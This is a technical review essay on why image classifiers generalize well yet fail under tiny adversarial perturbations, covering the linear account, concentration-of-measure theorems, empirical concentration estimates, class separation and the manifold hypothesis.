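# What the coexistence of generalization and adversarial fragility says about the structure of natural data

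## Accurate on ordinary data, wrong after tiny changes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The best classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights). Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. These networks label new photographs with few errors, but they also give wrong labels, often with high confidence, when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has changed it slightly, on purpose, so that a model errs but a person's judgement of it stays the same. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect this weakness, mentions an example outside image classification, malicious software that attackers modify to evade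 a detector while keeping its harmful behaviour.

Neither accuracy on new images nor fragility would be surprising alone. A network that had only memorised its training images would be fragile, but it would also do badly on new ones. The combination needs explaining, and researchers have drawn several conflicting conclusions from it about natural data. Some blame the number of values in an image. Others point out that natural images vary in far fewer ways than that number allows, that they contain predictive patterns people never notice, or that natural data are regular enough for simple rules to capture. Researchers also disagree about how much of the fragility comes from the data and how much from the networks.

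### Measuring the two facts

Researchers measure a model's accuracy by training it on part of a collection of labelled examples and counting its correct answers on the rest, the test set. Both parts come from the same distribution, or probability law over inputs and labels. Generalization here means accuracy on new examples from that distribution. It does not cover distribution shift, where the inputs in use follow a different law from the training data. A test score averages over ordinary inputs, so it gives almost no information about inputs that the distribution hardly ever produces.

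Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. This count is called the ambient dimension of the data. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is usually 150,528.

The size of a change is usually measured with a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into one number. Xiong and colleagues describe the common ones. L0 counts how many values changed, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget is the largest size an attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the standard budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about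 3% of the range.

Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test inputs that a model keeps labelling correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The result is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack that nobody has devised yet might succeed where the known ones failed. The usual set is AutoAttack, which combines two versions of an iterative gradient search, a search aimed at the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026).

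Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its tables show how far apart the two measures still are.

| Data and L∞ budget | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust entry (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
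| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Most robust entry (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust entry (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

With ordinary training, an attacker can change the network's answer on every image it had classified correctly. The best defended networks still lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet, where the attacker's budget is half as large. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the CIFAR-10 leader first. The exact figures deserve some caution, because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% accuracy under attack for MeanSparse, a rival model, while the *RobustBench* table lists 73.10%. Croce and colleagues record the best known estimate and invite others to submit attacks that lower it, which may account for the difference.

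The budget is a convention that only approximates human perception. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the leading CIFAR-10 model and then showed people the altered images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label for a human viewer. Those images are not strictly adversarial examples, and a network that labeled them as people do would be marked wrong. Part of the remaining gap is therefore measurement error, though this is negligible for an undefended network with 0.00% accuracy under attack.

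### The puzzle of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested whether a network that labels an image correctly also labels nearly identical images correctly, as one would expect, since a tiny change does not normally turn one kind of object into another. For each image x, they searched for the smallest change r, measured in L2, that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r while every pixel stayed within its legal range. They found such changes for every sample they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

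Szegedy and colleagues saw a contradiction in a network generalizing well yet failing on inputs that look just like test images. They guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. The rational numbers take up no length on the number line, but every interval contains some. If the guess is right, the network's errors would form countless tiny pockets that random sampling would almost always miss but a directed search could find. They said they did not deeply understand how often such inputs occur.

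### What an explanation has to cover

An explanation has to account for what the damaging changes look like, as well as how close the errors are to ordinary inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and plotted the most damaging change to its inputs. To a person, the pattern looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

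These changes look like noise, but random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with tailored changes whose typical size per pixel was 0.063. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Adversarial examples also transfer: an example made for one model tends to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on the first half raised the error of a network trained on the second half to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a size of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A differently shaped network also trained on the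 first half failed on 98% of the enlarged examples. Transfer is strong but far from complete, and it weakens when the training images differ.

A single small change can even fool a network on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built up one pattern by going through a set of ImageNet training images one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would, then trimmed the pattern so that it altered no colour value by more than 10 of 255 steps. The finished pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images not used in the search, depending on the network. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed the labels that each of five other networks gave to at least 53% of images.

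Finally there is the price of resisting. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the learner trains on inputs perturbed to raise its own loss (its penalty for wrong answers). Formally, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the loss, δ the change and ε the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with ten small steps, each of which moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss and then clips the total change back to 8/255. By their count this makes a training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Their record model also needed 300 million synthetic images, where CIFAR-10 itself supplies 50,000 for training, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

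Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared those on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. Among exact matches, the average losses are 7.9 and 14.0 points.

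### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the picture of scattered pockets and proposed a simpler mechanism, which a linear classifier illustrates. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Changing the input by η moves this score by w·η. If each value can change by at most ε (an L∞ budget), the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the score then moves by εmn. For fixed ε and m, this shift grows in proportion to the number of input values.

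Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has weights that are all plus or minus 1, and each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every value changes by the full amount in the direction that raises the score, the score shifts by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the direction of each change is random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. Both changes look like faint speckle, but the first shifts the score about 55 times as much.

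Whether a shift of 96 is large depends on how far the scores are from zero. The attack succeeds exactly when an image's score, signed so that positive means the correct class, is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 14, and a shift of 96 would be enough to change the sign of nearly all of them. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the effect on real images depends on how the learned weights align with those correlations.

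The factor of 55 is an instance of a general result. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be on the order of √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to do comparable damage. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to an attacker who may use only m randomly chosen directions, for whom the factor falls to about √(d/m). With 31 of the 3,072 directions, roughly one in a hundred, the attacker needs a change only about ten times the minimum, so damaging directions are easy to find even for someone who cannot pick the best one.

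In Goodfellow and colleagues' test on 3s and 7s, the linear model's error rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel moved by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that leaves the digits legible. For deep networks, they used the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient shows how the loss responds to each input value near the given image, and they moved each value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. That single step raised the error rate of a network with several layers to 89.4%. Such a crude method should have failed if the network were highly irregular around each image. When they kept moving in the same direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide continuous range, which is direct evidence against the idea that the errors lie in small, isolated pockets.

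The linear account explains much of the list, including why random noise is weak and why the effective changes look like noise. Universal changes are also unsurprising, because in a linear two-class model the most damaging pattern depends only on the weights and is the same for every image of a class. Transfer follows if different networks learn similar weights from the same task, and Goodfellow and colleagues found some support for this. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3% when the linear classifier was replaced by a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored templates.

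*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that linearity does not explain all of the deep network's mistakes or all of the transfer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of these errors, describes networks as nearly linear around an image in most directions but sharply curved in a few, and the vulnerable directions tend to be among the few. Unlike a linear model, a deep network could in principle be flat around every training image and still separate the classes, so something must explain why ordinary training does not find such a solution. Most important here, the formula εmn contains nothing about images. It shows that many small weights acting together make a model fragile, but not why natural data lead a learner to such weights or why the resulting rule is so accurate.

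### Facts about data and facts about learners

Fragility is a property of a trained model. A set of photographs has no decision boundary, so we need an argument to infer anything about the structure of the photographs from the fragility of networks trained on them.

In a simple invented example, one input value is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and each of 3,071 further values leans towards the correct class by only 0.01, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that reads only the first value is always right, and changing every value by up to 8/255 cannot alter its answer. A classifier that adds up the other values gets a total that leans towards the correct class by about 31, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so it is also right practically every time. But the same small changes can shift that total by 96 and reverse its answer. The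 two classifiers have indistinguishable test scores on the same data, but only the one that relies on the weak clues is fragile, so the fragility depends on the learner as well as the data.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat people and networks as two classifiers that both generalize well but use different information in the images. Human vision is the best evidence that a classifier can be accurate on natural images without being fragile. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a person's, and most of the attacks people have faced so far were designed against machines.

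One kind of evidence for a conclusion about the data is a pattern that holds across learners that differ as much as possible. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate images, which rules out the quirks of one training set as the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that averaging twelve separately initialised networks barely helped, leaving an error rate of 91.1% under attack, which rules out the quirks of one training run. But networks that share a design and a training method may also share a bias, and transfer between them cannot separate that bias from the structure of the images. Their radial basis function network behaved quite differently on the same digits. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. It also generalized poorly, so it does not show that a model can easily be both accurate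 and robust to small changes.

The other kind of evidence comes from holding the learner fixed and changing the data, such as by relabelling perturbed images and training a new network on them. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on the influence of data and found links between robustness and the number of training examples, their dimension, the distance between classes and the accuracy of the labels. They also found two weaknesses in this literature: most formal results concern very simple artificial distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves, and most experiments use only images. A theorem about bell curves can show that a mechanism is possible, but researchers still have to measure whether photographs or sentences meet its assumptions.

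## Does high dimension make fragility unavoidable?

In the linear account, many small changes add up, and the total grows with the number of input values. From 2018 onwards, several groups proved a much stronger result about high dimension. For certain kinds of data, every classifier has adversarial examples near most inputs, whatever its design and training. If photographs were data of that kind, their structure would make every classifier fragile, including human vision. It is still unknown whether natural images meet the assumptions of these proofs.

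### Concentration of measure

The proofs rest on a geometric effect called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that is not extremely small lies close to almost every point. The simplest example is the surface of a sphere with radius 1, where one coordinate of a random point gives its height above the equator. On an ordinary globe, every height between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In n dimensions, the squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical height is about 1/√n. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018, and more than 99% of the surface lies within 0.05 of the equator.

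The southern hemisphere and all the points within 0.05 of it together cover about 99.7% of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other region covering half the sphere grows less when enlarged by the same distance. At least 99.7% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.05 of any such region, even one scattered in a thousand pieces. By comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart.

Small regions need only a slightly longer step. Of all regions covering 1% of the surface, a polar cap grows most slowly. On a globe of radius 1, this cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 3,072 dimensions it starts at 0.042, because only 1% of the surface lies higher than that. A step of 0.042 therefore enlarges the cap to a hemisphere, and a second equal step enlarges it to 99% of the sphere.

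### Theorems about every classifier

If the polar cap is the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, the same geometry puts an error near almost every point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task to which this reasoning applies exactly. Their data lie uniformly on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by sliding each point along its own sphere, so that it stayed in its class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

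Their theorem assumes that the data are uniform on the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors there. If its accuracy is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

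The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and with unlimited data it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on only a million points, it also made no errors on 20 million samples, but 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the effects of the wrong lengths average out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards a few of the bad axes. High dimension thus allows many classifiers that are almost perfectly accurate but have badly distorted boundaries.

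*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the general rule that a classifier with error rate α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have an error within the budget ε, and h(α, ε) is the smallest share of the data that can lie inside or within ε of a region holding at least a share α of the data. The rule holds for any data, but it guarantees a high adversarial risk only if h is large.

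Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They assume instead that each class is spread out, so that its probability density on the sphere is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. The rest of the sphere then covers at least half, and enlarging it by ε leaves out only a tiny remainder. Points in the remainder are the only safe ones, and a class with bounded density cannot have much of its probability there. A random member of the class is therefore either misclassified or within ε of another label with probability at least

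1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is at least 86% even if V is a million. The result applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts any change of label as an adversarial example, and the true classes lie next to each other when data are spread this widely.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for the cube, with changes measured in L2. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) later corrected a misprinted exponent in it, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In the corrected bound, the probability that a point from the class is vulnerable to a change of size ε is at least 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the class's highest density, relative to a uniform density of 1. With U = 1, fewer than 1% of points are safe from a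 change of size 1, although opposite corners of the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 55 apart.

The guarantee of fragility on the cube nearly vanishes for the L∞ budgets that most experiments use. If a boundary depends only on whether the first pixel value is below 0.5, a budget of 8/255 enlarges the half below 0.5 from 50% to 53.1% of the cube, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary instead depends on whether the sum of all 3,072 values is below its midpoint, and the values are independent and uniform, the same budget can shift the sum by six standard deviations, which enlarges the lower half to practically the whole cube. High dimension therefore allows extreme fragility here but does not force it, because the effect depends on the boundary's orientation.

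*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it, that a smooth function generates the images from random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A small change to those numbers is enough to reach another label, and because the function is smooth, the image changes only slightly. The theorem again holds for every classifier, but generated images may differ from real photographs in the properties that matter.

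### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Noisy copies of one photograph are spread almost uniformly over a sphere, although photographs themselves are not. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to apply the geometry to real networks. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of an image's n values produces copies that lie close to a sphere of radius s√n around the image, or about 55s for CIFAR-10.

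Suppose a flat boundary passes near the image and 1% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary determines whether a copy crosses it. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation s, whatever the number of dimensions, and it exceeds 2.33s in 1% of cases, so the boundary must be 2.33s from the image. With s = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 and a typical noisy copy is at 5.54, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be at 0.17, nearer than the boundary. For a given error rate and noise level, extra dimensions therefore make the noise much larger overall without bringing the nearest error any closer.

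Ford and colleagues checked how well trained networks fit the flat-boundary prediction. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the prediction for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, whether or not they were trained with noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

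The agreement is looser for single images. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula uses this rate to predict an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise also gives an exact bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within 2.33s of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. A flat boundary keeps the copies as far from errors as the bound allows, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to that limit. The theorem assumes nothing about photographs because it uses only the distribution of the noise. However, it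 doesn't bound the distance from the original clean image to an error.

These results explain much of why adversarial examples are so close, but they don't explain why networks make errors under noise. People easily recognize images at noise levels where networks fail, and training on noisy images only partly helps. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of s = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Moving a flat boundary out to a distance of 0.5 would require an error rate below about three in ten million under noise of s = 0.1.

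Resistance to small changes does not always come with resistance to noise. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network, whose decision boundary was far from flat, withstood small changes better than an ordinary one but handled noise no better.

### How concentrated are real images?

We can use the function h to test the theorems on data. To show that concentration does not force a high adversarial risk, we only need to find one region that contains, say, 5% of the images and has few others within the perturbation budget. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would have a realistic error rate and still be robust on almost all other images.

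Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for such regions by covering the densest clusters of images with boxes and treating everything outside the boxes as the error region. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead used flat cuts through the image space, at right angles to directions in which images vary strongly. On artificial bell-curve data, where the exact answer is 84.13%, this method gave 84.18%. On real images, flat cuts did far better than boxes. Each entry below shows the share of test images in the error region, then the share in the region or within the budget of it. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

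| Data and L∞ budget | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

A hypothetical classifier that errs only on the darkest 5% of photographs shows how a flat cut can leave so few images at risk. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower an image's average brightness by about 3% of the full range. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so only those close to the cut-off are vulnerable.

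On CIFAR-10, a classifier with an error rate of about 5% could have an adversarial risk as low as 6.3%. The leading model on the *RobustBench* table has an error rate of 6.3% and an adversarial risk of 26.3%. Concentration of measure can account for only about one percentage point of that model's 20-point gap between error rate and adversarial risk. The estimate shows that a robust classifier could exist, but not that any training method would find it.

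Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that this measurement ignores the labels. With two bell-curve classes, the best error region lies at the far end of one class, where any sensible classifier is right. Real classifiers make their mistakes elsewhere, often on images that people also find ambiguous. They scored this ambiguity using labels that many people had given to the CIFAR-10 test images. An image scores 0 if everyone chose the official label and 1 if another label was equally popular. The images that leading robust models got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

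When Zhang and Evans allowed only error regions with an average ambiguity of at least 0.17, their estimate of the highest possible robust accuracy fell from 90% to about 82%, for a classifier with an error rate of 8%. The lower figure is more realistic, but the true limit could be higher, because they searched only regions made of boxes and finding a better region can only raise the estimate. Mahloujifar and colleagues' box-based search had also put the limit at about 82%, but a search using flat cuts raised it to 93.7%. The leading model's robust accuracy is 73.71%, about eight points below even the 82% estimate.

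### Separated classes and small volumes

A robust classifier also needs the classes to be far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance is 0.212, almost seven times the standard perturbation limit of 0.031. In a reduced version of ImageNet it is 0.180, against a limit of 0.005, after excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In a dataset of house-number photographs it is 0.094, against a limit of 0.031, after excluding three faulty images out of 73,257.

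Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate if the classes are separated. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A cat image is then at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the original cat image and more than r from any other class, so its label stays the same. The CIFAR-10 measurement gives r = 0.106, more than three times the perturbation budget.

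However, this classifier has to know every image that a class could contain, and a real learner has only a sample. Wide gaps in a sample are also weak evidence that the classes themselves are separated, because random points in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. The 10,000 sphere points of Gilmer and colleagues were at least 1.25 from each other, so they would have passed the same test under any labels, even random ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the distributions behind them. A better reason to believe in the separation is that a change of 8/255 rarely alters what people see in a photograph.

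In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) identify the property of the data that the impossibility theorems depend on. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer name "localized" for such data.

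Pal and colleagues prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized, and if the classes are equally common, all of them must be. A classifier labels an image robustly when the image lies deeper than ε inside the region assigned to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. So if a classifier labels most of a class robustly, those images must occupy a minute part of the space.

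Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues show that one does exist if the sets are also separated by about twice the perturbation budget, apart from a small overlap. In one of their examples, one class is packed around a single point of the sphere and the other is spread over the rest. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples here, because the packed class has unbounded density. A single hyperplane separates the two classes robustly.

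Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localized real image classes are by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and calculating its volume. For vegetable seeds photographed at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n), where n is the number of pixel values, 3,072. That is about 10^(−1,067). At 96 by 96 pixels, where n is 27,648, the average volume was about e^(−2.91n). These volumes are rough and may be too small, because the researchers added altered copies of each photograph to get enough images for the calculation, and the copies are not independent samples.

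Even a large error would not make the impossibility theorem informative about real attacks. A class confined to a box this small has a density of at least 10 to the power 1,067 in places. That makes U so large in the bound of Shafahi and colleagues that the bound stays below zero until changes reach an L2 size of about 28, half the diameter of the cube. Successful attacks on networks need changes of around 1 or 2, and often far less.

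### Human vision and the limits of scaling

Pal and colleagues prove that the existence of one robust classifier would show that natural images are localized, and they point to human vision as a very good, though imperfect, example. The impossibility theorems apply to people as well as networks. People make some errors on photographs, so if images were as spread out as those theorems require, imperceptible changes should be able to alter what people see in most images.

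The limited evidence on people mostly suggests that fragility is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of the entire attacked CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 74% for the leading network. However, the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people.

Such changes can also slightly influence human perception. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of images altered to fool networks and asked which looked more like a given class. Participants chose the image altered towards that class slightly more often than chance. This small bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a reversed judgement, but it suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, to very different degrees.

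Scale alone has not brought networks close to human robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks to their size, training data and computation. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, so large further gains from scaling present methods would take an impractical amount of computation. This limit is close to estimated human accuracy, which suggests that it comes largely from attacked images that no longer fit their labels rather than from high-dimensional geometry. However, the limit is extrapolated from models that reach 74% at best, and a different design or training method could follow another curve.

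### More pixels, same pictures

The most direct way to test the effect of dimension is to change the number of pixels while keeping the pictures the same. Shafahi and colleagues did this in a thought experiment that replaces every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not meaningfully change the limits on robustness. If every classifier of the small digits can be fooled by a change of L2 size ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits can be fooled by one of size bε, and the reverse also holds. The larger change is just as faint because it is spread over b² times as many pixels.

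Networks with ordinary training became much more fragile on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks instead withstood changes about twice as large each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra fragility of the ordinary networks came from their training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which depends on how many ways the images vary rather than how many pixels they have.

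Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used real high-resolution images reduced to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, because copied pixels add no information. They trained 192 networks to recognise seeds, dishes of food, or the AI system that had generated a picture. For each network, they measured the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest size, this figure fell about sixfold for the most robust food classifiers and more than twentyfold for the classifiers of AI-generated pictures. For food, the typical change fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 of the 255 steps per value. Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger change, but the extra amount also shrank as resolution rose.

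Fragility per pixel grew with dimension even though the image classes became more localized, the opposite of what one would expect from the impossibility theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry and data or network design.

The extra pixels cannot force the decline, because a classifier for 256 by 256 images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a robust network built for 64 by 64. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would gain nothing from the higher resolution. This classifier would be only as accurate as the small network, however, and the larger networks were usually more accurate on unaltered images. They presumably gained that accuracy from fine detail, which may also be the source of the additional fragility. The decline was steepest for AI-generated pictures, where Malekzadeh Goradel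 and colleagues suspect that classifiers depend on weaker clues.

High dimension explains why a change chosen to fool a network can be so much smaller than the random noise the network tolerates, and why a rule can have errors close to almost every input yet almost never fail on a test. It does not explain why networks learn such fragile rules from photographs. Photographs occupy so little of the space of possible images that far more robust rules should exist.

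## How few dimensions natural images and text occupy

Photographs fill a tiny share of the space of possible images, but a set can have a tiny volume without having few dimensions. For images with 3,072 pixel values, a box half as wide as the full range of each value takes up about 10^(−925) of the space, yet a point inside it can still move in 3,072 independent directions. The manifold hypothesis is the stronger claim that natural data vary in only a few directions around any given point. If true, it helps explain how networks learn from so few examples, but it also means that in thousands of directions the training data barely constrain the network.

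### The manifold hypothesis and its weaker forms

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space close to any of its points. The surface of the Earth, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) states the strict form of the manifold hypothesis, which is that data with D coordinates lie on an unknown manifold whose dimension d is smaller than D. This d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent factors, such as pose or lighting, needed to describe one data point. The manifold may curve through all D coordinates, so data with a low intrinsic dimension need not fit into a flat d-dimensional slice.

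Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give two intuitive reasons to believe that natural images occupy few dimensions. Random pixel values almost never form a natural image, and slightly deforming a natural image gives another natural image. The first reason supports only the claim that natural images occupy a small volume, which is also true of the box, and neither reason gives a value for d.

The strict form also requires the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, doubt this, because a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1. They propose that images lie on several separate manifolds with different dimensions. Estimated dimensions differed between classes in every dataset except the house-number photographs. To test whether the manifolds are separate, they used generative networks that map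 random numbers to images continuously and so cannot produce a set with gaps. Training one network per class gave better CIFAR-10 images than training a single network with the same computing budget (an error score of 133 against 147). Splitting the images at random instead of by class gave a worse score, 155. The method failed on CIFAR-100, possibly because each class has too few images.

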